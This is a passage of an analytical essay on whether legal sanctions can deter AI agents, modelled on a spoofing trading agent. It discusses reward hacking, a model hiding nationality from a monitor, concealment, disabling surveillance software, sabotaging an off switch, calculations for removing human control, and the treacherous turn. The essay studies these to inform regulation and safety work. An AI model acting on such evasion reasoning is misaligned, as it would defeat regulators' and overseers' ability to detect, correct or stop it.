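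Certainty of punishment still has an advantage over severity when the agent's assets are limited. If the agent can lose only 400 and puts the chance of punishment at 0.2, no increase in the fine will deter it, but raising that chance to 0.3 will. A regulator dealing with poorly funded agents should therefore spend its money on detection. Nagin's evidence suggests the same for people, but here the reason is the agent's limited assets rather than its psychology.

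Calculating agents also respond more suddenly than people do. If police catch slightly fewer burglars, a few more people may take up burglary, because people differ in how much they could gain and how much they fear prison. But a thousand copies of the same trading agent with the same information would all change their behaviour at the same point. With 300 at stake, they would all start spoofing if their estimate of p fell from 0.34 to 0.33. A regulator would therefore be wise to set the sanction well above the minimum.

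Agents built on language models may not multiply probabilities and losses in this way. They learn from text that people wrote and might learn people's habits of judging risk from it. Experiments can test this by varying the stated risk of detection.

### The agent's estimate can be wrong

The agent's estimate of p can be too low or too high. Suppose the regulator sanctions half of all spoofers but the agent believes it sanctions one in five. The agent spoofs and loses 50 on average. The threat has failed to deter it, even if the regulator punishes it. Now suppose the regulator sanctions only one spoofer in ten but the agent believes it sanctions half. The agent trades honestly, even though spoofing would earn it 70 on average.

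A language model might underestimate the risk of being caught because the enforcement figures in its training data are several years old. If the regulator has since installed better surveillance software, the software will catch more offenders but will not deter an agent that has not heard of it. An agent might also think that past detection rates do not apply to it because its method is new or it is better at hiding than earlier offenders.

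A regulator with few inspectors may want agents to overestimate the risk of being caught, so it could publicise its successful cases and keep quiet about the rest. This might work for a while, but an agent that spoofs and isn't caught has evidence that the risk is lower than it thought. If it shares its trading records with its copies, they have that evidence too. Agents that discover the regulator exaggerated one threat also have reason to doubt the next one, even if the regulator intends to carry it out.

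Agents that overestimate the risk of punishment can become too cautious. Honest traders often cancel orders because prices have moved, and a regulator might mistake some of these cancellations for spoofing. An agent that exaggerates this danger may stop placing orders that other traders would gladly have accepted. Nerantzi and Sartor explain that economists see the requirement of criminal intent partly as a way to prevent this. If only deliberate manipulation is punishable, people who do something useful that occasionally causes harm have less to fear. This helps only if the agent expects the regulator to be able to distinguish deliberate manipulation from honest trading.

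### From the offence to the sanction

Before a sanction reaches an offender, someone has to notice the offence, trace it to the right agent and carry out the threat. If p₁ is the probability that someone notices, p₂ the probability of a correct trace once someone has noticed, and p₃ the probability that the sanction follows once the trace has succeeded, then

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Multiplying three fairly high probabilities can give a low one. Suppose the exchange's software flags 80 per cent of spoofing, investigators trace half of the flagged cases to the right agent, and the regulator fines half of those agents. Then p is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2, and a sanction of 300 is too small. Perfect software would raise p only to 0.25, but perfect tracing would raise it to 0.4, which is enough. If any of the three probabilities is zero, p is zero however high the other two are.

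Spoofing is relatively easy to notice because an exchange records every order and cancellation. Other offences may leave no record, or may leave one that nobody checks. An agent can also try to lower any of the three probabilities.

### Working out which AI did it

Arbel and colleagues illustrate how hard it can be to trace an AI's actions with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent, Claude 6.1-Agent, speed up his home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service running on another company's model, and sends out small, cheap agents called Qwens to examine nearby routers. The Qwens in turn consult an AI mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the man that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Something that identified itself as a particular build of Claude authorised one of the connections, but nobody admits to having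 run it, and the Qwens no longer exist.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two questions that an investigator might ask. The first, which they call the problem of "thin" identity, is which human the AI was working for. An answer would allow a court to sanction whoever was responsible. The second, the problem of "thick" identity, is which AI agent carried out the act, where an agent is something with a stable and coherent set of goals. This second question is the one that matters for deterring the AI itself.

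The second question is hard to answer even if the investigator has complete records. The eighteen Claudes might be one agent or eighteen, depending on whether they share their goals. Systems from different companies may cooperate so closely that they behave like a single agent. A long-running agent may have its model, instructions and memories replaced one after another until nothing of the original is left. A copy of an agent may inherit all of its memories or only some. Nobody can yet read a model's goals directly from its parameters, so the investigator has to infer them from behaviour, and two agents with different goals can behave alike.

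Sanctioning the wrong AI does not deter the one that offended, unless the offender cares what happens to the other. Mistakes also weaken the threat against agents that the regulator usually identifies correctly, because obeying no longer guarantees safety. Suppose the trading agent believes that it has a 0.5 chance of a sanction if it spoofs and a 0.2 chance if it trades honestly, because the regulator might confuse it with another agent. Spoofing adds only 0.3 to its risk. With 300 at stake, this is an expected cost of 90, so the agent spoofs. If q is the chance of being sanctioned despite obeying, the condition for deterrence becomes

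(p − q) × S > G

A sanction of 400 would deter the agent again, but honest agents would then lose 80 each on average because of the regulator's mistakes.

A regulator that can't identify the offender might sanction everyone who could have done it. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian court that ordered identical twins to pay child support because a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit it. This approach is right for copies that share a goal but less reliable for agents with separate goals. Suppose the regulator fines ten unrelated trading agents 300 each whenever it detects any of them spoofing. An agent that expects the other nine to trade honestly has a good reason to do the same. But if it is sure that another agent will spoof and be detected, it will pay the fine whatever it does, so it might as well spoof too.

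The A-corp is meant to make most of this detective work unnecessary. Each use of the company's credentials would leave a digital signature, and a national registry would list the company's human owners and the public keys for checking its signatures. An investigator could trace a purchase from the AI that made it to the AI that authorized it, and then to the company. She would not have to decide how many agents were involved, because the company would pay regardless of the number. Arbel and colleagues expect that AIs with control over the same A-corp will mostly come to share its goals, so a sanction on the company will affect the agent responsible.

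Arbel and colleagues do not expect everyone to adopt this system voluntarily, because some AIs may present false credentials and some people would rather not know which AI they are dealing with. They therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

Requiring AIs to sign their actions would work well on an exchange, which could reject any order without a valid signature. It would be less effective against the offence in the paper's own story, where the AIs got into the contractor's network by entering default passwords. A router that accepts a default password doesn't also require a signature, and an AI that wanted to commit such an offence would have every reason not to sign. The registry could therefore show who paid MeshBoost, but not necessarily who connected to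 the router.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A regulator may know which agent broke the rules and still decide that punishing it is not worth the trouble. If the agent can predict this, the threat will not deter it. The economist Henry Thompson analyses this problem with a simple game in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). An AI that cares nothing for human welfare wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can either let it keep the zinc or pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI. They might fine it, limit its electricity or computing power, cut off its internet access, or keep a bond that it has posted.

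The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and the humans punish it. The humans do best if the AI buys the zinc. If it steals, they have to compare the harm, H, of losing the zinc with the cost, C, of recovering it and imposing the sanction.

Thompson predicts what the AI will do by working backwards from the humans' decision. Suppose that buying the zinc is worth 40 to the AI, stealing it is worth 100, and stealing it and being punished is worth −60. The humans lose 80 if they accept the theft and 50 if they punish it. Once the AI has stolen the zinc, they are better off punishing it, and the AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If they would lose 90 by punishing the theft, they would be better off accepting it, so the AI would steal the zinc.

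The threat is therefore credible only if C is less than H. The severity of the punishment for the AI is not part of this comparison, so if the humans would not carry out the sanction, changing the AI's payoff from −60 to −6,000 makes no difference. A harsher sanction may even make the threat less credible, because severe sanctions often cost more to impose. An exchange might be willing to fine an agent that handles a fifth of its trading but not to ban it, since a ban would drive away customers. Threatening the ban could then deter the agent less than threatening the fine. This is another limit on Becker's trade between certainty and severity, since a larger S can reduce p.

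Thompson accepts that some thefts will be too small to be worth punishing, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. But small thefts can add up. If the humans lose 10 from each theft and would lose 50 by responding, an AI could steal ten times and do 100 of damage without any one theft being worth a response. The humans could avoid this by punishing an early theft at a loss to discourage later ones. Thompson's game cannot represent that strategy because it ends after one theft.

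The game also treats humanity as a single player that bears the harm and pays for the sanction. In practice, these are often different people. If the owner of the zinc loses 80 and a regulator has to spend 50 from its budget, the regulator may decide not to act even though H is greater than C. Angry victims may also insist on a punishment that costs more than the harm. An AI that expects this will be deterred, even though the punishment would be a waste of money by Thompson's standard.

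A bond makes a threat more credible because it makes the sanction cheaper to impose. If the humans already hold the AI's money, they need only keep it, whereas recovering it after the theft might involve a long and expensive investigation. They could make the threat more credible still by having the AI lose the bond automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether the sanction is worth imposing. But somebody would still have to establish that the AI stole the zinc.

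In Thompson's game, the humans always know about the theft and who committed it, so C and H alone determine whether the sanction follows. If the humans detected the theft only some of the time, a credible threat might not be enough to deter the AI. With the numbers above, the AI would steal unless it thought the chance of detection was higher than 0.375.

Thompson concludes that even an AI with alien goals will obey the law if sanctions are credible, because obeying then gets it what it wants with the least loss. This assumes that the AI is too weak to escape the sanction, although the humans are not strong enough to make theft impossible. He then considers an AI powerful enough to undo or evade any punishment. If the humans tried to sanction it, they would lose C on top of H and the AI would lose nothing, so they would never try, however small C was.

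The humans might still be able to make a credible threat without overpowering the AI. Thompson supposes that several such AIs each dominate their own area, and that some of the humans can move their zinc production to a rival's area. They would have reason to leave if the rival would take less from them, so the local AI can expect theft to reduce its future supply. At best, this threat leads the AI to take less zinc, still without paying for it, and only if the AI gives enough weight to the zinc it could take later.

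## Agents that do not look far enough ahead

The rule that an agent refrains when p × S exceeds G leaves out when the gain and the sanction arrive. *Dynamic Perspectives on Crime* (McCrary, 2009) describes Becker's model as treating a crime as a "point-in-time bet". But spoofing pays within seconds, while a regulator may need a year to investigate it and impose a fine. An agent that gives little weight to next year could be certain that the fine is coming and still ignore it.

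### Discounting, cut-off horizons and separate sessions

An agent that discounts takes later outcomes into account but gives them less weight. Economists and computer scientists usually represent this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies an outcome's value by δ for each step of delay. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 100 counts as 90 when it is one step away and 81 when it is two.

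An agent with a cut-off horizon gives no weight to anything after a certain point. Developers often train AI systems in episodes, such as one game or one conversation. A system that pursues only the reward it can get in the current episode may value rewards late in the episode as much as early ones, yet have no reason to avoid a loss that comes a minute after the episode ends.

An agent may also not care what happens after its session ends. If a language-model agent's only goal is to book one table, a fine next month would hinder other sessions, whose success it doesn't care about. An agent without memory of earlier sessions may still care about later ones, as when a trading agent forgets each day's trades but pursues its user's long-term profit. But if an agent doesn't know it offended yesterday, it can't take into account a higher penalty for repeat offenders.

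### When the fine comes ten steps later

If t steps pass between the gain and the sanction, the condition for deterrence becomes

p × δᵗ × S > G

A 0.5 chance of an immediate fine of 300 deters the trading agent from spoofing for a gain of 100, because the expected fine is 150. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and the fine comes ten steps after the gain, the agent multiplies that 150 by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The result is about 52, which is less than the gain, so the agent spoofs. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the fine above about 574.

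| Steps between gain and sanction | Discounted expected cost of a sanction of 300 | Sanction needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | more than 200 |
| 3 | 109 | more than 274 |
| 5 | 89 | more than 339 |
| 10 | 52 | more than 574 |
| 20 | 18 | more than 1,645 |

An agent with only 400 to lose cannot lose 574, so delaying a fine can make the agent impossible to deter even if an immediate fine would have worked. If the agent ignores everything after the ninth step, no sanction at the tenth step will deter it, however large.

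Only the delay between the profit and the fine matters here. If the profit from spoofing also took ten steps to arrive, the agent would discount it and the fine equally, and would trade honestly.

The length of a step matters too. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 discounts very little from one step to the next, but if each step is a minute, it gives a fine due in thirty days only about 1.3 per cent of its full weight. A software agent that takes many steps a minute could look many steps ahead and still ignore court penalties because they come too late.

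These calculations assume that the agent discounts every step at the same rate. People tend to discount hyperbolically, giving an outcome t steps away a weight of about 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means less patience. Suppose the trading agent does this with a k of 0.2. If it can spoof now and the fine would come ten steps later, it values the gain at 100 and the expected fine at 50, so it spoofs. But thirty steps earlier, it would have valued the gain at about 14 and the fine at about 17, so it would have planned to trade honestly and then changed its mind when the opportunity came. A regulator could use this by letting agents commit themselves early, for example by giving up the ability to cancel large orders.

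### Florida's eighteenth birthdays

Some evidence about delayed punishment in people comes from a predictable change in how the law treats them. In Florida, juvenile courts usually handle crimes that people commit before they turn 18, and the harsher adult courts handle the rest. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2009) followed 64,073 young people whose first recorded felony arrest came before they were 17, and looked for a sudden drop in serious offences at the eighteenth birthday. Jobs, schooling and maturity also affect crime, but they don't normally change overnight, so a sudden drop would suggest that the threat of adult punishment had deterred people.

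The odds of arrest fell by about 1.8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the expected time in custody after an arrest rose by about 230 per cent, from roughly 63 days to 207. The data rule out a fall in the odds of 11 per cent or more.

Lee and McCrary compared this with the predictions of a version of Becker's model in which offenders think about the future. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, which is typical of patient people, the model predicts that arrests would fall by more than nine-tenths. They concluded that the offenders probably had short time horizons. The extra punishment would begin only after about two months in custody, so someone who hardly thinks two months ahead would see little difference between the two sentences. In the model, only the first day of a sentence deters an offender who doesn't care about the future at all.

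An earlier draft, *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, described potential offenders as "extremely impatient, myopic, or both". The later version is more cautious, with good reason. For their main model to predict a drop as small as 11 per cent, the discount factor would have to be 0.71 a day, so a day in prison ten days from now would count for about 3 per cent as much as one today. Impatience seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lee and McCrary acknowledge that young offenders may greatly underestimate the risk of arrest or the length of adult sentences, and that the result also depends on how many of them were close to indifferent about offending. Other studies disagree about how much long sentences deter. Lee and McCrary report that one study of released Italian prisoners found a response several times larger than the largest response consistent with their own results.

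The adult courts did seem to reduce crime in another way. About 20 per cent of those arrested just before turning 18 were arrested again within thirty days, compared with about 10 per cent of those arrested just after. Lee and McCrary think this is mainly because the adult courts kept them locked up for longer. Incapacitation works even on impatient offenders, and switching off an AI agent would likewise work even if the agent were short-sighted.

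### Why a designer might want a short-sighted agent

Spoofing brings a gain now and a loss later, so short-sightedness makes it more attractive. But short-sightedness makes many of the plans that worry AI safety researchers less attractive, because they involve a loss now and a gain later. Suppose an agent could give up 100 units of utility now to secretly acquire influence that would be worth 250 to it in ten steps. A fully patient agent would do it, but one with a discount factor of 0.9 would not, because it would value the influence at only 87. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple model, in which an agent has an incentive to confront humans and seize power only if its discount factor is above a certain threshold.

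An early design based on this idea was BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes it running on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, though no real computer could run the algorithm. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and BoMAI pursues only the reward it can get before then. Since it cannot affect the outside world until the rewards have been given out, gaining power there would not increase its reward. Threatening to fine BoMAI after the operator left would not deter it either, and it might still have a reason to mislead the operator during the episode.

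Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried a more practical method in *MONA* to prevent reward hacking, which is when a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of the rewards that follow several steps later, so a system can learn to set up a trick in one step that earns reward in another. MONA strengthens an action only for the reward at that step, as if the discount factor were zero. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds to this reward according to how helpful she expects the action to be later. The system can therefore learn long plans, but it has an incentive to learn only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

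In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured rewards were high, but its programs did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned lower measured rewards but wrote better programs.

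In another experiment, the model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then make a decision using only its rewritten version. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The conventionally trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch it. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality. In a simple simulated world, the researchers also varied how far ahead the agent was trained to plan, and found that longer horizons made it more likely to block a camera so that it could score twice.

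MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Hacking also returned when the researchers based the overseer's approval on what happened later instead of a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because it may also prevent a system from learning good strategies that people do not understand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that a naive version of short-sighted training could produce agents that cannot plan for the long term.

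A short-sighted agent thus has reason to commit fewer kinds of offence, but those are harder to deter. It has little reason to spend months building secret influence, but it still has reason to spoof, because the profit is immediate and the later fine that would otherwise outweigh it counts for little or nothing.

MONA's overseer could partly make up for this by scoring spoof orders low because she knows they lead to fines. But that penalty would apply only during training, so the agent would not respond if the regulator later doubled the fine. However, short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues note that a language model may have a "character" that leads it to pursue long plans its training never rewarded. Such a model might also respond to a distant fine.

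### Bringing the cost forward

The most direct remedy is to sanction offenders sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fine of 300 deters the trading agent only if it comes within three steps of the gain. Cutting the delay from ten steps to five raises the expected cost to 89, which is still too low. An exchange can usually act faster than a court, for instance by suspending an agent mid-session. But quick decisions may lead to more mistakes, and sanctioning honest agents weakens the incentive to be honest.

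An exchange could avoid the delay by charging for the conduct as it happens. Suppose a run of spoofing requires 200 cancelled orders and the exchange charges 0.6 for each cancellation. Spoofing then costs 120 and brings in 100, so even an agent that cares only about the present would not do it. Nobody has to detect the spoofing or prove what the orders were for. But an honest trader who cancels 50 orders because prices have moved would also pay 30.

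Alternatively, the exchange could take 300 as soon as its software flags a suspicious order and return the money if an investigation clears the agent. An agent whose horizon ends before the investigation does would give no weight to getting the money back, so the loss would be as bad as a fine. It would avoid spoofing, but also honest trades that the software might flag by mistake.

A bond does not help if the refund comes after the agent's horizon, because the agent has already paid the deposit and does not care about getting it back. If the agent instead discounts the future, a large bond can still work. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 0.5 chance of forfeiting a refund of 600 ten steps later counts as a loss of about 105, just enough to deter an offence worth 100.

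One could instead lengthen the agent's horizon, so that it cares about events further in the future. Its user may want this, since she will still have to pay the fine when it arrives. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses this kind of mismatch between the user's and the agent's horizons for agents that can run out of resources, and finds that an agent may take risks over a short horizon that it would avoid over a longer one. But a longer horizon also restores the agent's motive for long-term schemes. If a designer has deliberately made an agent short-sighted, moving the sanction closer is therefore safer than extending the horizon.

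### How language models treat delay

Developers do not normally give a language-model agent an explicit discount factor, so researchers infer one from its choices. A standard questionnaire offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates (k) below 0.005 a day for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a model would value $100 in a hundred days at more than $66 today, and a person at about $43. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and also found the models among the most patient.

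If these answers reflected how models act, a fine some months away would deter them better than it deters people. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Some of the answers in *Artificial Finance* imply a discount factor above 1, which would make a later payment worth more than the same payment now. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fit a hyperbolic curve, but it left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis. Most of the models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not show the orderly pattern one would expect, in which a larger reward for waiting makes a model more willing to wait.

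The answers also depend on wording and context. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) got some reasoning models to choose later rewards by giving them future-oriented prompts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that seven models were initially patient, but adding a sentence about pressure raised their discount rates 2.8-fold. Four of the models accounted for most of the increase. The same sentence had a much larger effect when the context included earlier conversation, apparently because the models took a repeated question as a request for a different answer. A threat that deters a model in a fresh conversation might therefore fail later in a long one.

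Being willing to wait for money is also different from working out what will happen later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked thirty models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

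*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina and Bogdanov, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. About 76 per cent of the agents waited until the end, but roughly half of those that gave in did so at the very start. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gave agents questions that required following a chain of linked facts. Agents that judged one step at a time often chose a first step that looked good but led them away from the answer, and they rarely recovered. Such agents could overlook a sanction in the same way, choosing a profitable order without considering the fine it would lead to.

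*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses simulated businesses to study whether agents notice the later effects of their decisions. For example, a customer who receives too little stock may order less several weeks later, and the agent has to connect the lost orders with the earlier delivery. A threatened fine should be easier to connect with its cause, because the regulator can state the offence, the penalty and the date in advance.

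## When it pays to evade the sanction instead of obeying

An agent that can foresee a fine can also look for ways to avoid paying it. The rule that an agent refrains when p × S exceeds G compares only two options, obeying and offending. Evasion is a third option, in which the agent commits the offence and uses resources to make the sanction less likely.

Suppose again that spoofing would gain the trading agent 100, and that the agent estimates a 0.5 chance of bearing the sanction, S. It can pay 40 to route its orders through borrowed accounts, which cuts that chance to 0.1. Compared with honest trading, open spoofing is worth 100 − 0.5S, and concealed spoofing is worth 100 − 40 − 0.1S, or 60 − 0.1S.

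| Sanction S | Open spoofing | Concealed spoofing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 55 | spoofs openly |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | indifferent between the two |
| 200 | 0 | 40 | spoofs and conceals |
| 400 | −100 | 20 | spoofs and conceals |
| 600 | −200 | 0 | indifferent between concealing and obeying |
| 800 | −300 | −20 | obeys |

Below 100, the sanction is too small to be worth evading. Between 100 and 600, the agent evades it through spoofing and concealment, and it obeys only above 600. The two-option rule predicted obedience from 200 upwards, so it is wrong for every sanction between 200 and 600.

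In general, if concealment costs c and cuts the agent's chance of being sanctioned from p to r, the agent prefers concealed offending to open offending when

S > c / (p − r)

and prefers obeying to concealed offending when

S > (G − c) / r

The second threshold rises steeply as concealment improves. If the borrowed accounts cut the chance of being sanctioned to 0.01, the sanction would have to exceed 6,000 to deter the agent, and if they cut it to zero, no sanction would work. Concealment makes no difference if it costs more than 80. Open spoofing stops being profitable at a sanction of 200, where hiding would save the agent 80 in expected losses, so at any higher cost the agent would behave exactly as the two-option rule predicts.

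The limit on what an agent can lose makes matters worse. If the trading agent can lose at most 400, it still comes out 20 ahead by spoofing and hiding it, so this threat never makes it obey. (The limit is really a little lower, because a court cannot take the 40 that the agent has already spent on hiding.)

### More severe sanctions and more concealment

In Becker's theory, the state chooses the chance of punishment, so a very high fine with few inspectors can look like a cheap way to deter offenders. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, assumed that offenders can spend money to lower their chance of being caught and fined. After counting the cost of that spending, he found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best.

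The legal scholar Chris William Sanchirico (2006) explains in *Detection Avoidance* that a sanction discourages an offence but also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on not getting caught. This spending weakens deterrence by lowering their chance of punishment. It also makes offending more expensive, which restores some of the deterrence but never all of it, because a rational offender would not spend more on hiding than hiding saves.

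Deterrence therefore depends on what Sanchirico calls the effective sanction, the lowest total of expected punishment and avoidance costs the offender can achieve. With a sanction of 300, open spoofing costs the trading agent 150 on average and concealed spoofing costs 70, so the effective sanction is 70, which is less than the gain of 100. Raising the sanction to 400 would add 50 to the expected cost of open spoofing but only 10 to the effective sanction.

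A regulator could easily mistake evasion for deterrence. Suppose it raises the sanction from 90 to 300. At 90, the agent spoofs openly and the regulator catches half of its offences. At 300, the agent hides its spoofing and the regulator catches only one offence in ten. The number of cases falls by four-fifths, even though the agent spoofs just as often. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (2008) finds that in some circumstances more repressive policies lead to fewer arrests and more crime.

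In the example so far, a higher sanction cannot make the agent offend more, because it makes both kinds of spoofing less attractive. But *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that harsher punishment or more enforcement can increase crime when offenders can avoid punishment. This could happen, for example, if an offender sets up concealment once and then uses it for several offences.

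Suppose the agent has two opportunities to spoof, worth 100 and 40, and the regulator fines each detected offence separately. Concealment now costs 80 but covers both. With a fine of 100, the agent does best by taking only the first opportunity, openly, for an expected profit of 50. It skips the second, which would bring in 40 but cost 50 in expected fines. With a fine of 200, open spoofing no longer pays, but hiding both offences yields an expected profit of 20, which is the 140 gained minus 80 for concealment and 40 in expected fines. Doubling the fine therefore makes the agent spoof twice instead of once. A fine above 300 would stop it altogether.

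Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, identify a different reason a harsher sanction can increase crime. In their model, each offender has only one opportunity, and the enforcement authority also decides how hard to look. A harsher sanction directly increases avoidance, but crime can rise only if the authority reduces its own effort, which it may do because concealment makes each extra inspection less productive.

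In the original example, this could undo a threat that was working. At a sanction of 650, concealed spoofing is worth −5 to the trading agent, so it obeys. The regulator then raises the sanction to 1,000 and dismisses some of its inspectors, which cuts a concealed spoofer's risk of being sanctioned from 0.1 to 0.05. Concealed spoofing is now worth 60 − 50, or 10, so the agent starts to spoof.

Offenders can also invest in better ways of hiding. *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models a fraudster who can secretly develop technology that makes fraud undetectable, and an inspector who can do research to catch up. If high fines or more monitoring deter detectable fraud too strongly, the fraudster invests in the technology. This starts an arms race that can increase the average amount of fraud.

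Software agents may have more reason than people to make this kind of investment. A method of concealment that cost 40,000 to develop would not be worth it for a single agent that could gain 100 from spoofing. But if a thousand copies with a common goal could all use the method, it would cost only 40 per copy.

### Changing how to offend

Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when a threat changes how, or how often, offenders commit crimes but doesn't make them stop. Bruce Jacobs (1996) described street crack dealers who kept selling but learned to recognise undercover police officers among their customers.

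The trading agent might change its methods without paying for anything. Suppose the exchange's software mostly flags runs of more than 200 cancelled orders. If the agent stops at 150, it earns 70 instead of 100 and cuts its risk of being sanctioned to 0.1. With a sanction of 300, it can expect to make 40, compared with 30 if it used borrowed accounts. The threat still does some good, because shorter runs probably mislead other traders less. But the number of cases again falls by four-fifths, while the harm may fall by only about a third.

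Restrictive deterrence partly succeeds if offenders do less harm, but fails if they only hide it better. The regulator cannot tell which is happening from the number of cases, and would need a separate measure of the harm, such as how often prices jump and then return after a burst of cancellations. The same problem arises in training, where developers who penalised visible signs of misconduct have sometimes ended up with misconduct that was harder to see.

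### Disabling whoever imposes the sanction

An agent can also avoid a sanction by making the regulator unable to impose it. Suppose the trading agent expects ten opportunities to spoof, each worth 100, and the sanction is 300. Hiding each offence would earn it 30 a time, or 300 in total. If it could secretly disable the exchange's surveillance software for 200, it could spoof ten times without risk and gain 800. Raising the sanction to 1,000 would make hiding unprofitable, but disabling the software would still earn the agent 800.

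Evasion is a serious problem for deterring goal-directed agents because the threat itself gives them a reason to evade it. A fine deters the trading agent only because the agent cares about profit, and that same concern gives it a reason to disable whoever would fine it. Similarly, the threat of shutdown gives an agent a reason to sabotage the off switch.

Human offenders also have a motive to evade sanctions, and some bribe inspectors or intimidate witnesses. But most cannot disable a regulator, and many would be ashamed or afraid to try. Nerantzi and Sartor's *machina economicissima* would have no such scruples and would attack the surveillance software whenever that was the most profitable option.

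An attempt to disable the sanctioner can fail, though, and the consequences may be severe. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) works out when an agent would lose more than it gained by trying to remove people's power to override it. The agent has to compare the risk it would escape with the help it would lose, and allow for the chance that the attempt fails.

Suppose the agent's goal would be worth 1,000 to it if nobody ever intervened, but the chance of intervention reduces the value it expects from obeying to 900. If it succeeded in removing human control, it would no longer face that risk, but it would lose electricity, repairs and other inputs worth 60, leaving it with 940. If the attempt failed, people would shut it down and it would get nothing. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 900/940, or about 96 per cent. If the lost inputs were worth 120,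 success would leave the agent with 880, so obeying would be better even if the attempt were certain to succeed.

Clark stresses that this holds only for a single round. Over time, the agent could build its own power supply or persuade people to watch it less closely, and wait to evade the sanction until the odds were better. Punishing failure more severely does little to deter an agent that is almost sure of success, and the penalty is again limited by what the agent can lose.

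The agent's dependence on human inputs such as electricity also protects humanity at large better than it protects any particular official, because the agent could lock a few regulators out of their own systems and still have electricity.

### An AI outside human control

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that deterrence would make sense against a powerful AI that had escaped human control. They think such an AI is unlikely to respond to threats and penalties as deterrence requires. They argue that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power.

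These are separate claims, and the first is less convincing. Generous and colleagues describe the AI as "self-preserving". An AI that copies itself and secures computing power to survive is acting on what it expects to happen and has something to lose. If someone could credibly threaten all its copies, it would have a reason to take the threat into account.

The second claim is much stronger because it doesn't depend on how the AI makes decisions. If nobody can find the AI's copies or cut off its computing power, it can reason correctly and still conclude that offending will bring no penalty. Thompson's model of an AI that can undo any punishment leads to the same result. A threat therefore has to influence the AI's decisions while people can still carry it out, including the decision about whether to escape.

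Generous and colleagues therefore recommend preparations that do not rely on the AI's fear of punishment: disciplined monitoring, studies of rogue AI on a machine isolated from outside networks, and teams and resources ready in case a malicious AI gets loose. These are mostly ways to detect or incapacitate an AI, although knowing about them might also make an AI less inclined to try to escape.

### The treacherous turn

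An AI that wants to escape but is too weak to succeed has good reason to behave well for now. Writers on AI safety call it a treacherous turn when an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. The AI's earlier good behavior would be poor evidence of what it would do later. If the trading agent has been honest for years because it could not safely disable the surveillance software, the exchange can infer little from that record about what the agent will do when it can.

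Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their A-corps, by letting AIs own property, might give a hostile AI the resources it needs to turn on people sooner. They do not claim that A-corps would remove this danger, but they give several reasons to think A-corps would reduce it.

Their first reply is that misaligned AIs would want resources anyway and would gather them less visibly if they had no lawful way to do so. The authorities can monitor and confiscate assets held in an A-corp. This helps only with the assets an AI chooses to hold there, and an AI planning a treacherous turn might keep others elsewhere, although it would have to acquire them in secret, which could be expensive.

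They also argue that A-corps would offer rewards as well as threats. An AI that can steadily earn money and spend it on its goals has more to lose by going rogue. But that money may also make going rogue more likely to succeed.

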